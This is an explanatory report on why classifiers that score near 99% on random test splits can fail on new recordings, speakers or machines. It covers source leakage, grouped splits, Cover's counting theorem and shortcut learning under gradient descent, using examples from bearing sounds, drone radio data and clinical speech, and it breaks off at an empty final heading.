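# Why near-perfect test accuracy can fail on new sources, and how to diagnose the gap

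## What a test score measures, and what counts as a source

A classifier is a program that sorts examples, such as images, sound clips or messages, into a fixed set of classes. Developers make most classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the program's internal settings to examples already labelled with their class. They then test the classifier on other labelled examples that they kept out of training. A high score on these test examples is the usual evidence that the classifier works, but it can be much weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier may score 99% on the test examples and do little better than guessing on recordings from another microphone or scans from another hospital. The strength of this evidence depends largely on what the test examples have in common with the training examples.

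### Training data, test data and scores

Developers train a classifier on one set of examples, the training data, and keep others aside as test data, because a classifier can memorise the examples it has seen. *Cross-validation*, a page in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case of a model that only repeats the labels it has seen. Such a model gets a perfect score on those examples and is useless on any others. This is called overfitting, and a test set exposes it because the memorised labels do not cover the test examples.

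The score from a single test set depends partly on which examples happened to land in it. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k parts, called folds, then trains the model on all but one fold and tests it on the remaining one. The developer repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, and reports the average of the k scores. With five folds, each example is used four times for training and once for testing.

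Both procedures rest on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short: every example, in training or test, comes from the same process, and no example holds extra information about another. In symbols, if P is the distribution that produces examples x with labels y, the error rate of a classifier f is

R(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from P.

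A test set estimates this error for the P behind the developer's own data, which may not be the P of real use. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, makes this distinction and adds that only different data or a different test procedure can close the gap, not a larger model or more data of the same kind.

The definitions of the scores here follow scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*. Accuracy is the fraction of examples that the classifier labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of that fraction over the classes, with each class counted equally. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, which combine precision (the fraction of examples assigned to a class that belong to it) with recall (the fraction of examples belonging to a class that are assigned to it). AUC, or AUROC, is the area under the curve that plots the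 true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The chance level is the score of a classifier that ignores its input. It is 0.5 for AUC, one divided by the number of classes for balanced accuracy, and about 0.5 for macro-F1 when two classes are equally common and the classifier guesses at random.

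The chance level for plain accuracy depends on the mix of classes in the test data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examines a voice dataset in which 75% of the speakers have Parkinson's disease. A program that answered "Parkinson's" for every speaker would score 75% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy.

### Ten recordings of two machines

An invented case shows where the i.i.d. assumption fails. An engineer wants a program that detects worn bearings from their sound. The workshop has two machines, A with good bearings and B with a worn one. The engineer records each machine five times, on different days, and cuts every recording into 100 short pieces. This gives 1,000 labelled examples, half "good" and half "worn".

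Each short piece is a segment. A source is whatever a group of examples has in common apart from their class. Here every recording is a source, since its 100 segments share a microphone position and one day's background noise. Each machine is also a source, one level above the recording, because it has its own motor hum regardless of the condition of its bearings. In other data, the source may be a speaker, a device, a hospital or a whole dataset.

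The worn bearing rattles, and a worn bearing would rattle in other machines too. The rattle is class-relevant structure, a property that marks the class in every source, including new ones. The ventilation noise on Tuesday and the hum of B's motor are source-specific features. They identify the source but carry no information about the bearings of a third machine. They still predict the class perfectly within the engineer's 1,000 segments, because every recording has only one label.

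Suppose the engineer makes a random split by shuffling all the segments and keeping 200 for the test. Each recording then has about 80 segments in training and about 20 in the test. The test is therefore in-distribution, meaning that its examples are new but come from sources already in the training data. A program that could only tell the ten recordings apart and look up the label of each would get all 200 right without using the rattle.

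Next, the engineer holds out two whole recordings, one from each machine. This is a grouped split, in which all the data from a source goes into either the training set or the test set. The test again has 200 segments, but the look-up rule has no entry for either recording. If the real program scores 99% under the random split and 80% under the grouped one, the source gap is 19 percentage points.

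The case also shows how misleading the figure of 1,000 examples is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a rough formula for how much independent evidence N examples hold when they come in groups of average size m:

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between examples from one group. Their illustration has 600 short stretches of brain-wave recording from 30 people, with ρ = 0.6, and these are worth about 48 independent examples. At the same ρ the engineer's 1,000 segments are worth about 17. Since nobody knows ρ precisely, Baygin and colleagues advise counting the groups themselves when the claim concerns new groups. The engineer has ten recordings and, for a claim about new machines, two machines.

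*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict the flight of very small drones, points out that cross-validation estimates performance under one specified way of dividing the data, and that some random splits suit their purpose. Here, the 99% is the right figure only if the program will be used solely on recordings that are already in its training data. Repeating the random split won't show how well the program handles new recordings. The engineer could reshuffle the segments a hundred times and get nearly the same score each time, because every reshuffle puts segments from the same ten recordings in both the training and test sets.

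### Three causes of a drop on new sources

A drop from 99% accuracy can have three causes, which often occur together. One is leakage, where the training data contains information about the test examples that would not be available in real use. In the workshop, leakage occurs because segments of the same recording appear in both the training and test sets.

Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examines a system by Liu and Szirányi that recognises ten rescue gestures in drone video, with a reported accuracy above 99%. Their data came from six people, and they kept a random 10% of the examples for testing. That is less than one person's share of the data, so the test set could not consist of people absent from training. Training and test accuracy rose together to above 99%, with test accuracy slightly higher, whereas ordinary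 overfitting would have produced a gap between them. Varga relied on the published split and curves and did not retrain the system with whole people held out, so the size of the drop in accuracy on new people is unknown.

Other work has measured this gap. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, used four radio recordings of each of two types of drone, which is very nearly the engineer's situation. Macro-F1 for telling the two types apart was 0.74 when segments of one recording could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.46, about chance, when whole recordings were held out. The drop is smaller in the Parkinson's voice data, where *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.892 when individual voice records were shuffled across the two sets and 0.693 when all of a speaker's records stayed in the same set. The 95%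 interval for that difference runs from 0.09 to 0.33, so the study is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

Leakage is common. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a review by Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 scientific fields whose results leakage had invalidated, and their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. These counts include kinds of leakage unrelated to sources. Some kinds do little harm. In the experiments in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, for example, fitting a scaling step on the full dataset instead of the training folds barely changed AUC.

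Source and class can remain correlated even after a clean split. All five "worn" recordings contain the hum of machine B, so when the engineer holds out one of them, the hum still predicts the label in both the other four and the held-out recording. Some of the 80% may therefore depend on the hum. The engineer cannot check this by holding out machine B, because the training data would then contain no worn bearings. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), which deals with real bearing vibration data, also warns that poor data collection can leave misleading correlations even when each physical bearing stays on one side of the split.

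Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, split five collections of clinical speech so that no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. They then trained classifiers only on stretches where a speech detector found no speech. On TORGO, a collection of speakers with and without dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles that produce speech), the weighted F1 score was 0.90 for these near-silent stretches and 0.87 for the full recordings. Weighted F1 is an average of the F1 scores for each class, in which larger classes count for more. Removing background noise lowered the near-silence score to 0.71, which suggests that the classifiers had relied partly on the noise.

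The result needs some caution because TORGO has 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people, and because dysarthria also affects breathing, which may remain audible between words. For the depression interviews in DAIC-WOZ, near-silence and full recordings both scored 0.74, but answering "not depressed" every time would score about 0.66 on the collection's mix of classes. With the same type of features, near-silence did worse than full recordings in both Parkinson's collections (0.65 against 0.75, and 0.46 against 0.74). The link between recording conditions and diagnosis seems to be strong in some datasets and weak or absent in others, so each dataset needs its own check.

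Finally, the new data may be harder or different in kind. A third machine might have a thick casing that muffles the rattle, or a type of bearing that squeals when it wears. A program that had learned the rattle well would lose accuracy on both, even if the original split had no flaws. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a method that divides a drop in performance into three parts: more of the hard examples that training already covered, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and examples that were rare or absent in training. A muffled rattle could belong to the first or the last part, depending on whether the training recordings included anything like it.

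In pure form, the causes would leave these traces in the workshop scores:

| Cause | Training score | Random split | Split by recording | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | high | low | low | low |
| Segments of one recording on both sides | high | high | low | low |
| Link between machine and class | high | high | high | low |
| New machines harder or different | high | high | high | low |

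A random split reveals only ordinary overfitting. A link between machine and class produces the same scores as machines that are just harder to classify, so the scores alone can't show whether a program relies on the hum or on a rattle too faint to detect. Finding out requires changing the hum without changing the rattle.

### Clever Hans, shortcuts and embeddings

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst describes a very similar experiment with a horse. Hans, whom a Mr. von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to read, count and calculate, tapping out answers with a hoof. Pfungst controlled what the questioner knew. Shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% when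 he could not.

The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after setting a problem, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. More questions of the usual kind would never have exposed this, because the questioner would have known those answers too.

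*Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (2017) credits Sturm with comparing the evaluation of machine-learning systems to the Clever Hans story in 2014, and "Clever Hans effect" is now a common name for success through an unintended cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, equates the effect with a shortcut. In this report, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the class in the training sources through features that do not carry over to other sources, such as "hum of machine B, therefore worn". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the main early paper on the subject, criticizes i.i.d. testing for drawing attention away from whether a benchmark measures the ability of interest. Following a rule of thumb from animal psychology, it recommends not crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain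 the result equally well.

To look for a shortcut inside a model, researchers often study its embeddings. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes for an example, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. To find out what information the embeddings contain, a researcher can train a linear classifier on them, called a linear probe, without changing the model. One probe might predict the state of the bearing, and another might predict which recording the example came from. A high score for the second probe means that the embeddings contain the recording's identity, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on that information to classify the bearing.

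## How a model can memorise recordings and still ace the test

A look-up rule that recognised the workshop's ten recordings would get every test segment right under a random split. A classifier would have to learn such a rule in training, and some datasets make that much easier than others. Shulman's July 2026 study of drone radio signals includes a simple mathematical model of when this happens. In the model, the risk is greatest when there are few recordings and many measurements per segment.

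### One axis for the class, the rest for the recording

Shulman treats a segment as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, with three parts:

x = m_y + b_r + ε.

All segments of class y share the class mean m_y, and all segments of recording r share the recording offset b_r. The noise ε is new for each segment and has standard deviation σ on every axis. The two class means lie a distance Δ apart on a single axis, and the offsets spread the recordings out along the other d − 1 axes. In the workshop, the class axis would measure the rattle, and the other axes would measure things like ventilation noise. Each recording has a single class, but its offset is random and independent of that class.

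Now take a segment from a recording that contributed nothing to the training data. The best classifier chooses the class under which the segment's values are more probable. On the offset axes, any given values are equally probable under both classes, so they cancel out of the comparison. Only the class axis is left, and the best rule there is a threshold halfway between the two means. This rule fails when noise pushes a segment more than Δ/2 in the wrong direction, so the best attainable accuracy is

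Φ(Δ/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In Shulman's simulation this ceiling is 0.65, which puts the class means only about 0.77σ apart. The size of the offsets does not appear in the formula. Making the recordings more distinct neither raises nor lowers what a perfect classifier could score on a new one.

Under a random split, the training data contain segments with the same offset as the test segment. If the offsets are large compared with the noise, the segments from each recording form a compact cluster with a single label. A classifier that learns each cluster's label will score close to 100%, however small Δ is. Its score can exceed the ceiling for new recordings by up to 1 − Φ(Δ/2σ), or 0.35 in the simulation. If the ceiling were 0.98, the excess could be at most 0.02, so memorisation can inflate scores most on hard tasks.

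### How many recordings a linear rule can memorise

A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. To memorise the recordings, it must put all the "worn" clusters on one side and all the "good" clusters on the other. Since the offsets are unrelated to the class, this is equivalent to separating arbitrarily labelled points. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often that is possible, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation.

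Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to give them two labels. Let C(p, N) be the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce, and then add one more point. Each labelling in the count extends to the new point with at least one label. It extends with both labels if some hyperplane that produces it passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) of the labellings extend both ways. Hence

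C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, N) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(p, N) = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1.

For three points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. Dividing C(p, N) by 2^p gives the chance that a hyperplane can produce a random labelling. This equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When p is no larger than N, there are too few tosses to get more than N − 1 heads, so the chance is 1. When p = 2N, it is exactly one half.

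With 20 dimensions, the figure Shulman uses for a worked estimate, 19 axes are left for the offsets. If there are R recordings per class, there are 2R points to separate, and the formula gives these chances:

| Recordings per class (R) | Points to separate (2R) | Chance that a linear rule can memorise them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 18 | 1 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.999 |
| 14 | 28 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.86 |
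| 19 | 38 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 48 | 0.07 |

A normal approximation that Orhan derives for large p also gives 0.86 at 16 recordings per class.

Shulman places exact memorisation at 2R less than or roughly equal to d, which here means up to about ten recordings per class, and says the inflation eases beyond that. This suggests that the chance of exact memorisation falls earlier than it does. At ten recordings per class the chance is still above 0.99999, and it does not reach one half until 2R is nearly twice d. Shulman advises treating a claim as unsupported when 2R is at or below about d. A dataset with 14 recordings per class would pass that check, although a linear rule could memorise its recordings 97 times out of 100. Even when no hyperplane gets every recording right, one may still get most of them right, so the inflation may remain.

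By the same arithmetic, more dimensions make recordings easier to memorise. If 512 numbers describe each segment, a hyperplane can reproduce any labelling of up to 512 recordings in general position. Real measurements often depend on one another and fill fewer dimensions than there are measurements, so the true limit may be lower, but it would have to fall below ten to protect a dataset of ten recordings.

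### A gap with two parts

Shulman tested the theory on artificial data with a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. Each tree classifies a segment by comparing one measurement at a time with a threshold. The scores are balanced accuracies from ten random seeds. With no offsets, the forest scored 0.628 under a random split and 0.617 under a grouped one, both slightly below the ceiling of 0.65. As the offsets grew to size 8, the random-split score rose to 1.000 and the grouped score fell to 0.492, about chance.

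The final gap, 0.508, is larger than the 0.35 that memorisation can add above the ceiling. The remaining 0.158 is how far the grouped score falls below the ceiling, because the forest failed to learn some of the class signal. That signal was still there, since the offsets never touched the class axis, and the forest had learned most of it without them. With large offsets, thresholds on the other axes sort the training segments by recording, and therefore by label, with fewer errors than any threshold on the class axis. The grouped split removes the benefit of these thresholds from the test but not from training.

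A source gap therefore combines an inflated score with a failure to learn, and in real data nobody knows how much of the gap comes from each, because the ceiling is unknown. If the ceiling had been 0.95, the same two scores would have meant 0.05 of inflation and 0.46 of lost signal, and a better model would be possible. With the lower ceiling, even a perfect classifier could do only a little better than chance, so the gap calls mainly for a more modest claim.

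### More recordings and more flexible models

When Shulman varied the number of recordings, the inflation eased only after R passed the separability threshold. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, had found a similar pattern using a nearly identical model with 4 to 32 simulated subjects in place of recordings. The gap was largest with few subjects and shrank as more were added, because each one became harder for the forest to identify. The random split still underestimated the error at the larger numbers of subjects.

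Saeb and colleagues also used real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone during six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Under a random split, the error was about 2% with only two people and stayed there as more people were added. Under a grouped split, it was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30 and the largest number of folds. Almost all of the narrowing came from the model getting better at recognising the activities of new people, and there was no sign that memorisation had become harder. That fits Cover's count, because 30 people doing six activities make 180 clusters, far fewer than the 561 measurements in each record.

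A forest can also memorise recordings that a linear rule cannot. Saeb and colleagues give an example with one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. No single threshold separates the healthy from the ill, but a decision tree can separate them with three. With ten records per person, a random split would give 100% accuracy and a grouped split roughly 50%.

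Under common settings, each tree in a random forest keeps splitting the data until it fits its bootstrap sample perfectly, as Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*. A bootstrap sample is a random draw, with replacement, from the training data. It leaves out about a third of the segments, but when every recording supplies dozens of them, nearly every tree gets some from each recording.

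Each recording contributes dozens of points with the same label. These points fill a region of their own, and under a random split the test segments land in that region. Wyner and colleagues argue that fitting the training data perfectly is often harmless, because averaging over many trees confines the effect of one mislabelled point to its immediate neighbourhood. Their argument does not cover memorised recordings, because each recording spans many points.

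*Which Leakage Types Matter?* shows that having test examples in the training data inflates scores more for some types of model than for others. The study duplicated rows across the split in about 2,000 datasets and measured the rise in AUC, divided by its standard deviation across datasets. At 10% duplication, this figure was 0.44 for logistic regression (a linear model), 0.90 for random forests and 1.11 for single decision trees with no growth limits. Segments of one recording are similar rather than identical, so the ranking of the models is a better guide here than the size of the effects.

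### Eight recordings of two drones

Shulman's real test used DroneRF, a public collection of radio signals between drones and their controllers. Allahham, Al-Sa'd and colleagues recorded it in one laboratory at Qatar University (*DroneRF dataset*, 2019). Two of the drones, a Bebop and an AR, have four recordings each, one for each flight mode: connected, hovering, flying, and flying while filming. Each recording lasts about 5.25 seconds. The comparison between the two drones therefore uses only eight recordings, about 41 seconds of radio in total. That is few enough recordings that a linear rule in 19 dimensions could memorise any labels assigned to them.

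Shulman's random forest had a macro-F1 of 0.742 here under a random split and 0.455 under a grouped split. The forest never reached 99%, but its grouped score is no evidence that it learned anything about the drones that applied to unseen groups.

A further experiment located the leak. Two receivers had worked at the same time, one on the lower half of the radio band and one on the upper half, so each flight produced two simultaneous captures. Shulman changed which pieces had to stay on the same side of the split:

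| What stays together | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, segments shuffled | 0.739 |
| Each half-band capture | 0.527 |
| Both captures of a flight | 0.524 |

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from keeping each capture whole. Merging the two halves of a flight made almost no further difference here, though simultaneous captures are an obvious source of leakage and Shulman still recommends merging them.

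The last row also shows how unstable these scores are. Whole recordings were held out, as in the main experiment, yet the score of 0.524 is well outside the interval of 0.439 to 0.470 that Shulman gives for the 0.455. That interval evidently leaves out much of the uncertainty that comes from having only eight recordings.

The test procedure may explain why the forest scored 0.455, which is below chance. Shulman held out one recording at a time, which left three recordings of that drone in training and four of the other. A model that finds no useful signal will lean towards the more common class, which in this setup is always the wrong one. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) demonstrated this in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* by holding out single examples from purely random data, where a fair test should give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged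 0.23 and random forests 0.48. Their remedy is to also remove a randomly chosen training example of the opposite class each time. In DroneRF, this would mean training on three recordings of each drone.

The flight modes could also lower the score. When the Bebop's hovering recording is the test set, the training data contain a hovering AR but no hovering Bebop, so any feature of the signal that reflects hovering is evidence for the wrong drone.

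This second possibility is a version of an objection that Little raised against Saeb and colleagues in a published exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Holding out a whole person may remove part of the pattern that the model needed to learn. The grouped score would then be low because the model had underfitted, and the gap would be weak evidence of memorised identities. The objection largely doesn't apply to Shulman's simulation, since the class axis is the same in every recording and the forest scored 0.617 under a grouped split when there were no offsets. It could apply to DroneRF, because each drone has only one recording per mode.

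Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, designed a test for this dispute. They keep the random split but shuffle the labels between subjects, giving all of a subject's records the same new label. The new labels have no real connection with disease, so if a retrained model still predicts them well above chance, it must be recognising the subjects. Underfitting cannot produce that result. The test serves the same purpose as Cover's formula, but it works for any model and any data, not just for linear rules and ideal points.

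For DroneRF, the p-value could not fall below 1/35, or about 0.03, even if the true labels gave the best score, because there are only 35 ways to divide eight recordings into two groups of four. The typical score on shuffled labels would be more useful than the p-value. If it were close to 0.74, memorisation alone could explain the random-split result.

The dataset is more limited when the task is to detect whether any drone is present, because all the examples without a drone come from one background recording of 10.25 seconds. Holding it out would leave no such examples for training, so Shulman could group only the drone recordings. AUC fell only from 0.985 to 0.978, and the share of drone segments detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 0.764 to 0.719. These small drops are weak evidence that the detector works elsewhere, because a classifier could score just as well by recognising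 this one background recording and labelling everything else "drone". Neural networks trained on DroneRF have reached 99.7% accuracy on this task in ten-fold cross-validation, and that figure has the same weakness.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that every recording has a single label. Where labels vary within a source, recognising the source may help very little. In *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, Karim and Hossain (2026) simulated surveys in which people from the same area resembled one another but could have different outcomes. Each sample had 60 areas but only 8 measurements per person, which in Cover's terms is also the opposite of DroneRF. With logistic regression, random folds overstated the AUC for new areas by only 0.024 at the strongest clustering tested. The overstatement was negligible when areas differed in their measurements but had no separate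 effect on the outcome. In three real health surveys, splitting at random and splitting by area gave results that differed by less than 0.004.

The model also keeps the offsets away from the class axis, which makes classification easier. In the model, averaging 20 segments of a new recording would cancel most of the noise and raise the best attainable accuracy from 0.65 to about 0.96. But placing a real microphone closer to the bearing makes the rattle louder in every segment, and averaging within the recording can't remove that. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, the measurements that distinguish the classes do shift from subject to subject. With the variation within subjects fixed at 1, increasing the differences between subjects from 0 to 2 lowers the best attainable accuracy on one record from about 0.94 to 0.76. Part of the fall in their grouped scores therefore reflects a harder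 task.

Shulman acknowledges that real measurements are nonlinear and that their recording-specific parts are correlated, but argues that this only strengthens memorisation. That may be true for a forest. But correlation strong enough to confine the offsets to a few dimensions would weaken memorisation by a linear rule, because Cover's formula depends on how many dimensions the offsets fill.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the offsets are unrelated to the class. If this holds, a memorised offset is useless on a new recording, so holding out whole recordings is enough to expose the problem. But the hum of machine B in the workshop is related to the class, so a split by recording cannot expose a classifier that relies on the hum.

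## Why training favours source features over class features

In the workshop, the hum of machine B and the rattle of its bearing both predict "worn" in every recording. A classifier could use either sound to label every segment correctly, so which one it learns depends on the training algorithm. Several mechanisms make it more likely to learn the hum, even when no recording appears in both the training and test sets.

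### A loud hum and a faint rattle

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed an artificial dataset that fits a larger version of the workshop. Suppose the engineer records 1,000 machines and takes one segment from each. Some machines hum loudly and the others quietly. The label y is +1 for a worn bearing and −1 for a good one, and each segment is a list of 300 numbers:

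x = (10z, y, δ).

The second number is the rattle, which always equals the label. The hum, z, is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 90% of segments. It is scaled to ten times the size of the rattle. The remaining 298 numbers, δ, are random noise, drawn anew for each segment.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and outputs "worn" if s is positive. A classifier with weight only on the rattle would make no errors on any machine.

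Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with small weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The product ys is the segment's margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the score moves away from zero on the correct side. Each segment pulls on the weight of its j-th number with a force of

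y·x_j / (1 + e^(ys)).

At the start, all weights are zero, so the denominator is 2. The average pull is 1/2 on the rattle's weight and (10 × 0.8)/2 = 4 on the hum's weight, where 0.8 is the 90% agreement minus the 10% disagreement. The hum's weight therefore grows eight times as fast, and because the hum is also ten times as large, its contribution to the score grows 80 times as fast.

The same formula explains why the rattle's weight is slow to catch up. When a segment has a large margin, the denominator is large, so the segment exerts almost no pull. The hum soon gives 90% of the segments a large margin, so they barely pull on the rattle's weight. Only the segments from loud machines with good bearings and quiet machines with worn bearings still pull hard.

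### Memorising the exceptions

The linear classifier in the experiment by Puli and colleagues could have learned to use the rattle from these exceptions, which numbered about 100, but it didn't. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data, but even after 50,000 passes through that data, it stayed below 40% on test data in which the hum agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples that fitted the shortcut and about 30% of those that did not.

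Training favours source features partly because cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps widening the margins even after the model classifies every training segment correctly. When a linear rule can separate the classes, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training segment a margin of at least 1.

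Using the rattle alone requires a larger sum of squared weights than using the hum and the noise together. To reach a margin of 1, the rattle needs a weight of 1, which squares to 1. The hum needs a weight of only 0.1, which squares to 0.01, to give the segments that fit it the same margin. The exceptions then have a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 to reach 1. The classifier can get this from the noise, because with many noise measurements every segment has a nearly unique pattern. For k exceptions and d noise measurements, the squared noise weights add up to about 4k/d. With 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise measurements, the total for the hum and the noise is about 0.05. Chance overlaps between the patterns raise this total, but it stays well below 1.

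In the actual experiment, exceptions were too common for the noise to replace the rattle so easily, but the 30% accuracy on new exceptions still implies that the hum outweighed the rattle. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise measurements. It can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In their tests on several image and language tasks, losses that rise again when a margin becomes too wide reduced shortcut use, which supports the margin explanation.

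Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the effect of the noise. Their shortcut also agreed with the label 90% of the time and was five times the size of the class feature. Without noise, the model learned the shortcut first, then used the class feature to fit the exceptions, and it classified new exceptions correctly. With noise, it memorised the exceptions instead. The training loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed the model towards the class feature.

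Neural networks trained on photographs show signs of the same process. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the inputs of fully trained networks. Predictions flipped far more often for training examples that contradicted the shortcut than for those that matched it, as expected if the network had fitted the exceptions one by one. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. Rebalancing its training data with the examples found this way raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

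Adding a few exceptions to the training data may therefore not be enough. The two-machine workshop is a worse case because its data contains no exceptions.

### Simple features come first

Training can also favour a feature because it is simple. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies data in which every input is +1 or −1, so no input has an advantage in scale. The true label depends on whether two of the inputs differ. Neither predicts the label alone, so a network has to combine them. A third input agrees with the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples.

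The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The resulting large margins then suppress learning of the true rule. When the network is trained on about as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed λ, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

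*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a picture of a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle made no difference, and neither larger networks nor ensembles helped. *From the Loss Landscape* reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicle, so networks can learn the harder feature even though ordinary training misses it.

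*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a feature's "availability" as how readily a network picks it up, as distinct from how well it predicts the label. Its experiments show that networks can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. According to its theory, this bias is inevitable in a simple nonlinear network but absent in a linear one. The linear classifier that memorised its exceptions seems to contradict this, but Bayat and colleagues' result suggests that a linear model settles on the shortcut only when it can use noise to memorise the exceptions.

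More data of the same kind can help or hurt performance on new sources. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. As the dataset grows, the errors a more complex rule avoids can outweigh its added complexity, so a network can move from a simple shortcut to a better feature. But it may also start to use complex features of the environment that don't carry over to new sources, in which case less data would have been safer.

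### Features with no link to the class

In the cases discussed so far, the source feature helps predict the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Feature Contamination* that neural networks can also learn background features uncorrelated with the label, and that these can cause failures on new data.

Suppose ventilation noise is equally loud in "good" and "worn" recordings. A common type of neuron, called a ReLU, outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. During training, some neurons come to respond to worn bearings and stay silent for good ones. Each "worn" segment pushes such a neuron's weight on the ventilation noise up. A "good" segment would push it back down, but a silent neuron has a gradient of zero, so no correction takes place. If z is the loudness of the ventilation, the average push is proportional to

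E[z · 1(active) | worn] − E[z · 1(active) | good],

where 1(active) is 1 when the neuron responds and 0 when it is silent. In a linear network, every neuron is always active, and the two terms cancel. In a ReLU network, the first term is close to the average of z and the second is close to zero.

The neuron now responds to the rattle plus the ventilation. In a workshop where the ventilation measurement has the opposite sign, the neuron's input falls, and if it falls below zero, the neuron stops responding to the rattle too. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this setting the error on the training distribution approaches zero while the error on the shifted distribution does not. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and background features that are positive in training and negative in the test. The formula implies that a background feature that averaged zero in training would cause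 little drift.

Their experiments with larger networks are suggestive but less direct. They trained new image networks to reproduce the embeddings of models such as CLIP, which cope well with unfamiliar images. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data. On unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies closed only about half of the gap between ordinary networks and the originals. The researchers argue that shortcuts in the originals' embeddings can't explain this shortfall, since they should have affected the originals as well as the copies.

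Recording both classes equally often in every source would remove the correlation between source and class, but the model could still make errors on new sources.

### Attraction, switch and failure

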